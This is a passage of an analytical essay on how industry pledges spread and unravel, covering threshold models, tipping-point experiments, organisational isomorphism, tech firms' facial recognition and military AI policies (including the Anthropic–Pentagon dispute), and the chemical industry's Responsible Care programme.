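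Suppose all ten firms in the first industry are in the pledge, and each firm's staying threshold equals its joining threshold. The founding firm then leaves for a reason of its own, such as a new owner. The most reluctant firm needs nine others and now has eight, so it leaves too. That leaves seven others for the firm that needs eight, and the exits continue until the pledge is empty. The outcome depends on which firm leaves first. If the most reluctant firm leaves first, the other nine still have enough members to stay. If the sixth firm to join leaves first, the four that joined after it also leave, and the first five stay.

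Now suppose each firm's staying threshold is three lower than its joining threshold, with a minimum of zero. The staying thresholds are then 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Three of the four firms with a staying threshold of zero can leave without anyone following, because each of the seven remaining firms still has six others in the pledge and none needs more than six. If the fourth also leaves, the firm that needs six others has only five, so it leaves too, and the rest follow one by one until nobody is left. The first three departures would have given an observer little reason to expect the fourth to end the pledge.

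The gap also makes the pledge's history matter. Suppose the three firms that left were the first three to join. The remaining seven would never have started the pledge, since each wanted at least three others in before signing, yet they can keep it going. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. It also appears in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter’s threshold model for social tipping*, which refines the model by separating people who are certain to act from those who only might.

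Several things could create such a gap. Critics can accuse a firm that withdraws of breaking its word, while a firm that never signed attracts little attention. A paint maker may also have bought machinery and trained staff for the substitute solvent, so returning to the old one would cost money. Or its managers may have found compliance cheaper than they feared.

Firms probably face less public criticism for withdrawing as more of them withdraw, since critics divide their attention and a second exit is less newsworthy than the first. This would make the pledge weaker than the example suggests. If the founder and the second firm left and attracted so little criticism that the gap between joining and staying thresholds disappeared, the other eight would leave too. The gap can even reverse if membership becomes more burdensome than expected. Suppose a lawsuit makes every firm's staying threshold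 one higher than its joining threshold. The most reluctant firm would then need ten other members, but the industry has only nine other firms, so it would leave, and the rest would follow without any outside push.

### When some firms count for more

So far every firm has had equal weight, but Granovetter also lets friends count double. In his example, 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and one person will join once half the crowd has. With equal weights, that person would stay out. But if 20 of the crowd are the person's friends and 15 of those friends are rioting, the person in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

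Similarly, if the founding firm in the second industry is a market leader that the others count as two firms, its signature is enough to bring in all ten. Its departure can also lead most of them to leave. Suppose the market leader is one of the four firms with a staying threshold of zero, and the others react to its exit as they would to four ordinary exits. Six firms then follow it out, leaving only the three that would stay even if no one else did. A critical actor, whose absence would defeat the purpose of the pledge, has even more influence, because some firms may care only about whether that actor has signed.

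Friendships do not always help a cascade. In computer simulations that Granovetter reports, adding friendships to the crowd in which all 100 people would otherwise be expected to riot usually left a single rioter. Adding them to the crowd that had stalled at one rioter rarely produced more than five or ten, so the complete cascade was more sensitive to friendships than the stalled one.

The model also requires that each person switches from unwilling to willing only once as numbers grow. Granovetter gives the example of a diner who avoids both empty and packed restaurants. Firms may treat some pledges the same way. A paint maker might want to sign when half its rivals have, but stay out when all of them have, because it would then be the only seller of the cheap product. If many firms think this way, membership may rise and fall without settling.

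### Hidden views

Sunstein (1996), in *Social Norms and Social Roles*, applied similar reasoning to norms, though he focused more on the risks of dissent than on exact numbers. People often follow a norm they privately dislike because they fear disapproval. When a few people openly defy it, defiance becomes less risky for the next person. Sunstein calls this a norm bandwagon, and it continues until a tipping point where people disapprove of those who keep the old norm. A norm entrepreneur can start the process by showing commitment, building a coalition and making defiance less risky. He concludes that social conditions are often more fragile than they look.

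Sunstein took the distinction between private and public views from the economist Timur Kuran, who calls hiding one's views preference falsification. Kuran used it to explain why revolutions surprise people. He argues, in a summary quoted in *Why Revolutions Appear Out Of Nowhere* (Appel, 2011), that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a trivial event that makes the opposition look slightly stronger can bring many of them into the open. Afterwards the revolution seems inevitable, because everyone can now see the discontent. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran adds that people dislike concealing their views, which may help explain why they stop so readily.

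Nobody can see the ten firms' joining thresholds. An industry in which every manager dismisses a proposed pledge might be one signature away from adopting it. Staying thresholds are hidden too, so a pledge may keep all its members for years even though most of them would like to leave. Members who want to leave may even criticise a firm that withdraws, which *Modelling social norms*, a review of formal models, calls false enforcement. Their criticism makes leaving harder for everyone, including themselves.

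Kuran's argument is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of a cascade, but it is hard to test. *Preference Falsification* (Sunstein, 2025) applies it to the French Revolution, the Arab Spring and the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. If researchers learn about hidden views only after a surprise, they can explain almost any surprise with it. Private surveys or internal company records from before the change would be better evidence.

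### A committed minority in the laboratory

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that varied the size of a minority to see what would happen, which historical cases seldom allow. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer randomly paired the members of a group and showed each pair a picture of a face. The two partners simultaneously proposed a name for it, earning money if their names matched and losing money if they did not. They saw only their own and their partner's choices and did not know the group's size. Even so, every group quickly settled on a single name.

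The researchers then added confederates who always proposed a different name. They ran five trials, each comparing a group with less than 25% confederates to one with at least 25%. In the groups below 25%, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. The new name always won a majority in the other groups. Confederates making up 25% to 27% of a group converted between 72% and 100% of the others, and a minority of 31% converted everyone. The largest minority that failed was 21%. In one trial, the group that failed had only one fewer confederate than the group that succeeded.

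Centola and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people choose the name that has worked best in their recent encounters. The minority has to be larger when people have longer memories, but it stays well below half. The researchers warn that 25% is not a universal figure. Earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40%, and *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) argues that much smaller groups may be enough.

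The result also does not directly support Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third figure. The confederates were following instructions and would not have switched back regardless of the consequences, while a firm that has signed a pledge may reconsider every year. The names given to faces were also conventions in Southwood and Eriksson's sense, since nobody thought the other name was wrong.

### Groups that keep a harmful norm

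*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studies when people abandon a norm that has become bad for them. The experiment divided 1,020 students in San Diego into 54 societies, most with 20 members. In each period, randomly paired students chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm in every society. Then, one by one, the students' payments changed until green was better for all of them. Everyone knew that this would happen and how fast.

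Partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the society was choosing the other colour, so the first people to switch paid the most. The tipping point is the share of the society that must have switched before switching pays even for someone who doesn't expect to influence others. It equals 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p, where b is the gain from one's preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty. If the gain is 14% of the maximum penalty, the tipping point is 43%. A larger gain or a smaller penalty lowers it. Some people will switch earlier because they expect their example to bring the change forward. Allowing for this, the researchers predicted that societies would change if the tipping point was below about 35% but rarely if it was higher.

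Each condition had six societies.

| Condition | Tipping point | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger gain from green | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Students set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 |
| Information on preferences in other societies | 43% | 4 |
| Fewer members | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for leading | 43% | 3 |
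| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 |

In the first four conditions, the model gave the right outcome for 23 of 24 societies. This fit is less impressive because Andreoni and colleagues had estimated some of the model's values from the same experiment. But the model also did well when they estimated the values from half of the conditions and used them to predict the other half. They report that it also gives the right result for all of Centola's groups.

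The baseline societies kept choosing blue even though every member would have gained if they had all switched to green. Letting the students set the penalty hardly helped. They raised it over time, especially after losing money to a mismatch themselves, which made the norm they disliked harder to abandon. Those who led a change usually earned less than they would have if everyone had stayed with blue, and they tended to be people who took risks and disliked conforming.

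By the time the poll took place, everyone could work out that most people preferred green, so it probably helped by giving them a shared moment at which to expect a change. With faster news, would-be leaders mostly saw that nobody was following, and they made fewer attempts. For an industry, this suggests that a meeting where firms declare their preferences might achieve more than continual reports on who has signed. Firms could also use a conditional pledge that takes effect only after enough of them have signed, as the mine treaty did with its forty ratifications. In the stalled industry of ten, a pledge that required all ten signatures would let every firm sign without the risk of being left alone.

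Experiments with students and online volunteers cannot show what share of an industry is needed to tip it. The subjects had fixed payoffs, no shareholders and no factories to convert, and random pairing made them equally important. Firms are fewer and unequal, and their managers can talk to each other. Firms can also profit from being different, whereas in both experiments a mismatch cost both partners money. The experiments are more informative about the mechanism, showing that a small change in numbers or costs can reverse a group's behaviour and that people can remain stuck with something none of them wants. If this happens when everyone knows the incentives and the stakes are a few dollars, it could plausibly happen among managers who have to guess what their rivals think. However, neither experiment tests the gap between the thresholds for joining and staying.

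### Telling a cascade from a common response

Ten firms that sign a pledge in the same month may not have influenced each other. Granovetter cites Max Weber's example of people on a street who open their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain. If most people would act, or refuse to act, regardless of what others did, a threshold model explains nothing, and Granovetter considers it in effect false. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* gives the more recent example of the handshake, which suddenly became inappropriate when COVID-19 broke out.

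Suppose a solvent causes a fire at a paint factory, and within weeks eight paint makers promise to stop using it. The fire may have frightened all eight, or it may have frightened a few and the rest copied them. The order in which they signed offers one clue. If this was a common response, the firms most exposed, such as those that store the most solvent, should have signed first. If it was a cascade, a firm should have signed soon after the rivals it watches most closely, even if its own exposure was low.

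The order of adoptions alone proves little, because some set of joining thresholds would fit any order. Granovetter acknowledges that inferring thresholds from the order is circular, and that the useful test is to predict a new case. David Dozier tried this in 1977 with data on when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He used 18 villages to estimate how women's thresholds depended on their circumstances, then predicted adoption in the other five. When those circumstances explained more than half of the variation, the threshold model predicted far better than standard methods, but below that level it did worse. Granovetter adds that Dozier could not have measured some of the circumstances before the period began, so even the successful predictions should be treated with caution.

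*Timing* helps distinguish a cascade from separate responses to the same event, if the dates are reliable. Responses to a fire should cluster soon after it and then tail off, while a cascade often starts slowly and speeds up as each signature leads to more. A signing ceremony, like the one for the mine treaty, can make decisions look simultaneous, so the dates of decisions are better evidence than the dates of signatures.

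Managers' stated reasons are easy to collect but less reliable, because a company would rather say that it acted out of concern for safety than that it copied a competitor. A private memo from before the signing, in which managers planned to join if the firm's two main rivals did, would be much stronger evidence of a cascade. A memo in which they recommended joining before any rival had done so would suggest that the firms were responding to a common cause.

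The best comparison is with firms not exposed to the event. A paint maker abroad, with different insurers and regulators and no stock of the solvent, has little reason to react to the fire. If it signs after its competitors do, it is probably following their example. If exposed firms sign and unexposed ones do not, the signers are more likely to be responding to the fire itself. But unexposed firms can be hard to find, since news of a fire travels and managers everywhere may expect new rules. New rules may not be an independent cause, because governments sometimes act in response to the same growing pressure that is changing firms' behaviour.

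Both explanations can also be true at once. In the industry that stalled at one member, suppose the fire lowers every joining threshold by one, except the founder's, which is already zero. All ten firms now sign. The fire made this possible, but nine of them still needed others to sign first. If the fire had instead lowered every joining threshold to zero, the list of members would be the same. The difference would matter if a firm later left. Members that signed only because others did might leave too, whereas those that signed because of the fire would have no reason to leave until they stopped worrying about fires.

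## How norms spread from one firm to another

Threshold models assume that firms react to one another, but they do not explain why. The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) offered an influential explanation in *The Iron Cage Revisited*. They argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main cause of similarity among organisations in the same field. Paradoxically, managers who each try to improve their own organisation end up making all of them more alike.

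The first process they describe is *coercive*. A firm gives in to organisations it depends on, such as a large customer, a bank or a regulator. If the biggest chain of hardware shops refuses paint containing a certain solvent, a paint maker will probably stop using that solvent, whatever its managers think of it. Of Finnemore and Sikkink's three motives for joining a cascade, legitimation is the closest match, since the firm needs the approval of others to operate. The match is loose, though, because the paint maker would lose the chain's orders if it kept using the solvent, even if nobody thought less of the firm. Material incentives probably matter more between firms than between governments.

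The second process is *mimetic*, meaning that managers who are unsure what to do copy other firms. This resembles conformity, although people copy for different reasons. One paint maker might adopt the market leader's substitute because it assumes the leader has tested it, and would switch again if its own laboratory found something better. Another might adopt it to avoid standing out, and would care much less about laboratory results. DiMaggio and Powell link imitation to unclear goals and uncertain technology, so it should be common among AI developers, who have few settled methods for judging whether a model is safe.

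Shared professional training is the third process, which DiMaggio and Powell call *normative*. Chemists who took the same courses and belong to the same societies bring similar standards to rival firms and keep them when they change jobs. Esteem is the closest motive, because people want the respect of colleagues in their field as well as their employer's.

Beckert (2010) argues that these pressures can drive organisations apart as well as make them alike, and that researchers need to find out when each happens. For instance, two paint makers that depend on different customers may face opposite demands.

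### Investors, customers, employees and governments

Investors can threaten a firm's access to money or its managers' jobs, but they often oppose costly restraint. In 2019, fewer than 3% of the votes cast by Amazon's shareholders supported a proposal to stop selling facial recognition software to governments. When large investors favour a standard, they can spread it to many firms at once because they own shares in all of them. Managers who respond to investor pressure are mostly seeking legitimation, although a fund manager who wants a good reputation among other fund managers may be seeking esteem.

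A firm can spread a norm by writing it into its contracts. Wolf and Schwindenhammer (2011), in *Vom Business Case zum Public Case*, describe how the oil company Shell, which first published its business principles in 1976, requires suppliers and partners to follow its code of conduct. Shell cancels or refuses to sign contracts with those that do not. Suppliers have no say in the code, which Shell chose for itself, but must follow it to do business with the company. Their compliance is therefore poor evidence of what they think is right.

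Employees have more influence when a firm would struggle to replace them. They also know more than outsiders about what the firm is doing. A staff protest can hurt recruitment, but it also threatens managers' standing with people they see every day and often trained alongside, so the desire for esteem is a plausible reason for managers to respond.

Governments and international bodies can invite firms to sign a common text, as the United Nations does with its Global Compact on responsible business. Signing offers a firm legitimacy through public association with the convener, and appeals to its desire to fit in with the other signatories. The invitation also gives each firm some assurance that its rivals will sign, which may matter more than the legitimacy. But each firm may be responding to the convener and not to the other firms.

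### Campaigners and pioneering firms

Segerlund (2010), in *Making Corporate Social Responsibility a Global Concern*, applies the norm life cycle to the idea that multinational companies should promote and protect human and labour rights where they operate. She follows five non-governmental organisations, including the Clean Clothes Campaign, and treats them as the norm's main promoters. In her account, the norm emerged in the 1970s and cascaded in the 1990s, when initiatives multiplied and campaigners targeted the sportswear company Nike. She finds only the beginnings of internalization.

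Segerlund's dates fit the model's sequence. But it is easier to show that initiatives multiplied than that companies acted with more restraint, since a company can join three schemes and change little in its factories. Corporate social responsibility is also too broad to pass Jurkovich's test, because it does not specify what a given company must do. A narrower norm, such as "a clothing company ought to check its suppliers for child labour", passes more easily, and campaigners could hold Nike to a demand like that. Segerlund's cascade may therefore have been several narrower norms that spread at different speeds.

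In Segerlund's account, campaigners make most of the demands and companies respond, but Wolf and Schwindenhammer treat some companies as norm entrepreneurs. Their article condenses a book they wrote with Annegret Flohr and Lothar Rieth, *The Role of Business in Global Governance* (2010). One of their examples is sustainability reporting. BASF, Ford, Shell and a few other companies published early reports on their environmental and social record, which created an expectation that large companies would report. Some also tested the first guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative, a body in which companies, campaigners and accountants write reporting standards together. Companies that published nothing began to look secretive, although nearly all companies had published nothing a few years before.

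The research team examined 256 companies that had helped to set or develop norms in at least one of six joint initiatives, on matters such as bribery, money laundering and working conditions. Most, 185, had done so in only one initiative, while 71 had done so in at least two. Ten of those 71 had been active in three or more: BP, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, France Telecom, Inditex, Rio Tinto, Sasol, Shell, Tata and UBS.

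All ten companies operated under widely differing national rules and drew the attention of international campaign groups. Wolf and Schwindenhammer consider both conditions necessary. A company that already meets strict rules in one country has a reason to want its rivals to meet them everywhere, and a company that campaigners are watching wants to keep public acceptance. A joint initiative also had to be flexible for a company to pursue its efforts there.

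The researchers trace two routes from there. On the first, companies with famous brands or consumer products act because a scandal would hurt them badly, and they prefer initiatives that leave them the most freedom, ideally ones without outside participants. On the second, companies believe they share responsibility for public goods, and they join initiatives they regard as legitimate. That belief may come from their home country's way of doing business or from their own traditions. The two routes can reinforce each other. The first is closest to legitimation in the 1998 model, while the second has more in common with the beliefs that drive the model's norm entrepreneurs.

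Wolf and Schwindenhammer think companies are guided less by a wish to do good than by the chance to do good and make money at the same time, though they do not deny that managers' convictions matter. Their conclusion is plausible for these ten companies, but it is less certain as an explanation of why some companies lead and others don't, because the conditions come from a study of the leaders. Many multinationals with famous brands face mixed regulation and hostile campaigners but have never proposed a norm.

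### Facial recognition and the police

In June 2020, three American technology companies limited their facial recognition business within four days of each other. A police officer had killed George Floyd in Minneapolis on 25 May, and protests against police violence had spread across the country. Critics had criticized the technology since at least 2018, when the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs, including those of IBM and Microsoft, misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.

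IBM moved first, on 8 June, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed using such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its program, Rekognition. The next day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in an interview that his company would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law grounded in human rights governed it.

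| Company | Limit in June 2020 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | No general-purpose facial recognition | In 2023, took a British government contract for a biometric system that includes facial matching for police and immigration officers |
| Amazon | No police use for one year | Extended in 2021 until further notice; its terms apply the moratorium to comparing faces in criminal investigations and exempt searches for missing people |
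| Microsoft | No sales to US police departments before a national law | Restricted access to its facial recognition service in 2022; in 2024, also barred US police from facial recognition through its Azure OpenAI service |

The order in which the three companies acted fits a cascade better than separate responses to the protests. In a cascade, the company with the least to lose promises first, which makes the next promise harder to avoid. IBM moved first, and it had much less business to lose than Amazon. If the companies had only been responding to the protests, the one most exposed to criticism should have moved first. That was arguably Amazon, which had sold Rekognition to police and had spent two years arguing with civil liberties groups about it. The short gaps between the companies' announcements also fit a cascade, since the protests had been going on for about two weeks before any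 of them acted.

Congress's work on police reform was another common cause, however. House Democrats introduced a reform bill on the day of IBM's letter, which Krishna addressed to the politicians working on reform. Amazon said that its moratorium might give Congress time to write suitable rules. It did not mention IBM, but that is only weak evidence that IBM had no influence on its decision. Smith said that Microsoft was not selling facial recognition to American police departments at the time, so the other announcements may have changed what the company said in public without changing much of what it did.

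Most likely, the protests lowered all three companies' thresholds for joining, and IBM's letter helped to set the date. If this was a cascade, it was a small one. NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which specialised in identification technology or had large businesses in it, kept supplying police. They were critical actors because a police force that lost access to Rekognition could buy from them instead.

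The three promises also differed in details that the headlines left out. Only Amazon's had an end date, and it has remained in force past that date. IBM's contained the phrase "general purpose", which let the company argue that the promise did not cover a system built for one government client. IBM said the British system was not for mass surveillance and helped officers identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs. Anyone who read IBM's 2020 letter as a promise to stay out of police facial recognition altogether would call the contract a breach.

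### Google's weapons pledge and its rivals

Employees played a much larger part in Google's limits on military work. The company had a contract under Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. He added that Google would still work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

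Rivals employed similar engineers and competed for many of the same recruits, yet the pledge did not cascade. In October 2018 Smith wrote that Microsoft would keep providing its technology to the American military, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, publicly defended such work. When Microsoft employees protested the following year against a contract to supply the army with headsets, the company kept the contract. The companies' managers disagreed about what a technology company owes a democratic government, and, as Beckert's work would suggest, shared pressure did not make the companies alike.

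Some newer AI developers adopted limits but soon loosened them. In January 2024, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies. It kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons or harm people, and said that some national security work, such as cybersecurity, fitted its mission. That December it agreed to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones.

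Meta's licence for its Llama models also forbade military uses. In November 2024 the company made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors but kept the prohibition for others. In February 2025 Google removed its list of forbidden AI applications, which had included weapons. Two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

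Three companies loosened their policies in thirteen months, which looks like a reverse cascade, and imitation probably had some effect. By 2025 critics had already used up their anger on two other companies, and a Google manager who wanted defence work could point out that competitors were seeking it. But the companies also shared a potential customer in the Pentagon, which was looking for suppliers, and all of them could argue that military AI had become more urgent because of rivalry with China and the war in Ukraine. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

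The differences between the new rules are also evidence against simple copying. OpenAI deleted a word that covered all military work but kept a ban on weapons. Meta exempted one group of users, and Google dropped its list. A company that was mainly copying would have had little reason to write its own version. The companies seem more likely to have wanted the same business and found it less embarrassing to pursue once others had begun.

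### When the customer is the Department of War

Anthropic had also loosened its rules for national security customers, but it still did not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It did military work with these limits in place, and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

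Relations worsened in January 2026, after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* recounts that an Anthropic employee asked an executive at Palantir, whose platform the military used to access Claude, about the platform's role in the operation. The question offended senior defence officials. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a later court opinion, reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department that same month to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused.

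The department could have bought from another company, but in March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for it. Anthropic sued in two courts under two laws.

Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation that month. In a ruling quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns. In August she set the designation aside under the law at issue in her case, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that she found the government had unlawfully punished a critic, and that it had continued to work closely with the company it was describing as a threat.

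In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department under the other law, which covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, and that Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant. It also found that the department had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that Congress had foreign saboteurs in mind. She warned that a contractor in this position must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

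A demand like Hegseth's acts on every supplier directly, so they can all change their terms without copying one another. If all of them accepted "any lawful use" within a month, they would be responding to the same buyer, even though the change would resemble a cascade. Their acceptance would not show that their managers had stopped believing in the limits. A developer's terms for its other customers are a better test of that. If it accepts the department's term but still forbids everyone else to build weapons with its models, it has made an exception for a buyer it is reluctant to refuse, much as Meta did in 2024.

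The designation did more damage than a lost sale, because the department's contractors also had to stop using Claude in defence work. The ban reached them through their contracts, much as Shell's code reaches its suppliers. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome list giving up Anthropic's products entirely among the options that contractors should assess. Anthropic warned that the damage could run to billions of dollars. Other developers can now estimate what a similar refusal might cost them.

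The appeals court's reasoning may give developers a further incentive to keep their pledges in contracts rather than build them into their models, because it makes the second approach legally riskier. The majority was troubled that Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits through training, so that a defence system using Claude might fail to act as expected. A developer that sets a limit only in its contract would give the department less reason for that fear, although it could still lose the work.

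Pressure of this kind can also make a norm harder to detect. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. If they do, their silence will be weak evidence of whether they accept its terms.

Anthropic's refusal is nonetheless good evidence that it took its two limits seriously, since it risked losing a large customer to keep them. It argues that current models are too unreliable to make lethal decisions without a human, but better models could remove that objection. Its worry about surveillance is likely to last longer, because it concerns citizens' rights and would grow as the models improved.

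The channels that DiMaggio and Powell described had opposing effects elsewhere in the industry. BGR reports that technology workers publicly lobbied against the designation while executives at competing companies pursued the work that Claude had been doing. Support for the limits seems to have been stronger among the people who build the models than among those who sell them. The department also depended on its supplier. According to The Week, the Washington Post reported in March that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. A supplier can hold to a norm for longer when it is hard to replace, but each rival that offers a replacement weakens its position.

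The department was defending its own norm, that private companies should not decide how the armed forces operate. Business scholars have a similar worry. Wolf and Schwindenhammer note that critics fault companies for appointing themselves as rule-makers without a public mandate, and the proposed remedy is for public institutions to oversee companies' self-imposed rules. The hope was that governments would hold companies to the public interest, but here a government used its power to remove a restraint that a company had chosen. Whether that served the public depends on whether the law already forbids what Anthropic refused to allow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that congressional oversight has not kept up with the technology. If he is right, "any lawful use" permits some of the surveillance that the company's limit was meant to prevent.

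## Signing a pledge and keeping it

Anthropic's refusal of the Department of War's terms was an unusually clear test of a company's limits, because the company publicly lost a large customer by keeping them. Most pledges are never tested this way. Once a firm is on the list of signatories, outsiders see little of what it does. A pledge can therefore spread through an entire industry without changing anyone's conduct, and economic theory suggests that this should happen often.

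### Free riding and the attraction of poor performers

Suppose ten paint makers all use a harmful solvent, which makes the public distrust the whole industry. Replacing the solvent would cost each firm $3 million a year. Each firm that replaces it improves the industry's reputation, which is worth $500,000 a year to all ten firms, including those that keep using the solvent. If all ten replace the solvent, each gains $5 million and spends $3 million. But a firm that quietly keeps using it while the other nine comply gains $4.5 million and spends nothing. Whatever the others do, a firm that breaks the pledge saves $3 million and loses only $500,000. If nobody can detect or punish a breach, all ten may sign and none comply.

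More generally, let *c* be the cost of complying and *b* the benefit that one firm's compliance brings to each of *n* firms. The industry gains from a firm's compliance if *nb* is greater than *c*, but the firm gains only if *b* is greater than *c*. When *c* lies between *b* and *nb*, each firm does best by free riding, enjoying the shared benefit while leaving the cost to others. A very large or famous firm may be an exception, because the industry's reputation is worth more to it. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, suggest that DuPont had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it would gain from joining a clean-up programme even if other firms free rode.

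Free riding explains why firms break a pledge but not why they sign it, since firms that stay out also share the benefit. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that firms can also profit from an association's lobbying without joining it. A firm that signs probably expects some private advantage as well, which King and Lenox think may be cover. Without a shared code, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Firms that adopt the same code look alike, and one that has an accident can argue that it was following accepted practice.

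A pledge that protects its members from criticism is worth most to the firms that attract the most criticism. Suppose Harrow uses a polluting solvent and Lindqvist does not. Complaints and lawsuits cost Harrow $1 million a year and Lindqvist $100,000. Joining the pledge costs $200,000 a year in fees but halves these costs, because critics give members the benefit of the doubt. Harrow would gain $300,000 a year by joining, while Lindqvist would lose $150,000, so only Harrow joins. Economists call this adverse selection. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses it alongside free riding and moral hazard, the temptation to make less effort once membership offers protection.

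If outsiders realise that members are dirtier than average, membership becomes embarrassing, and any clean members have a reason to leave. An audit can reverse the incentive. If Harrow had to replace the solvent to remain a member, it would spend $3.2 million a year to avoid at most $1 million in complaints, so it would not sign. Lindqvist would pay only the fee, and might earn it back from shops that prefer certified paint. Customers could then learn something about a firm from its decision to sign, if they trusted the auditors and cared about the result.

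### Two kinds of decoupling

In their 2012 review *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell divide decoupling into two forms. In *policy–practice decoupling*, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out, as with Harrow. In *means–ends decoupling*, the organisation carries out the policy, but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. A paint maker might appoint a solvent officer, train its staff and file every form on time, yet release as much solvent as before.

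Means–ends decoupling can happen without bad faith, since the solvent officer may work hard and believe in the job. This form of decoupling is also harder to detect, because an auditor can confirm from a firm's records that the training took place but has to measure the air to learn whether it helped. Bromley and Powell think it is becoming more common because organisations under pressure to be accountable adopt and document procedures whose results are hard to measure.

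### Bhopal and Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides the best-studied case of a pledge that spread widely without much sign of compliance. On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes it as the deadliest industrial accident on record. A Union Carbide plant in West Virginia also had a leak soon afterwards.

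Other chemical companies suffered too. Insurers became reluctant to cover even chemical operations that posed no danger to the public. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. A Dow Chemical vice president said his company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from someone else's accident.

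Barnett and King compare this shared reputation to a common pasture or fishery, which each user can damage at everyone's expense. King and Lenox point out that fishermen have to deal with overfishing itself, because otherwise they run out of fish. Pollution, however, harms chemical companies mainly by damaging their reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing what people think instead of what its members do.

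The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada in the mid-1980s. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Members of the American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, ratified theirs in October 1989, and the association made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than a hundred management practices covering emergency planning, pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport and customers' use of products.

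The codes listed practices for companies to follow but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox observe that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

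Antitrust law was part of the reason, since it restricts how far competitors can punish one another. The association relied instead on meetings where managers could exchange methods and laggards would feel embarrassed in front of their peers. King and Lenox therefore used the programme to test whether the pressures that DiMaggio and Powell described (coercion, imitation and shared professional values) could change companies' conduct without formal penalties.

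### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, until 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they expected from a plant of its size and product line that year.

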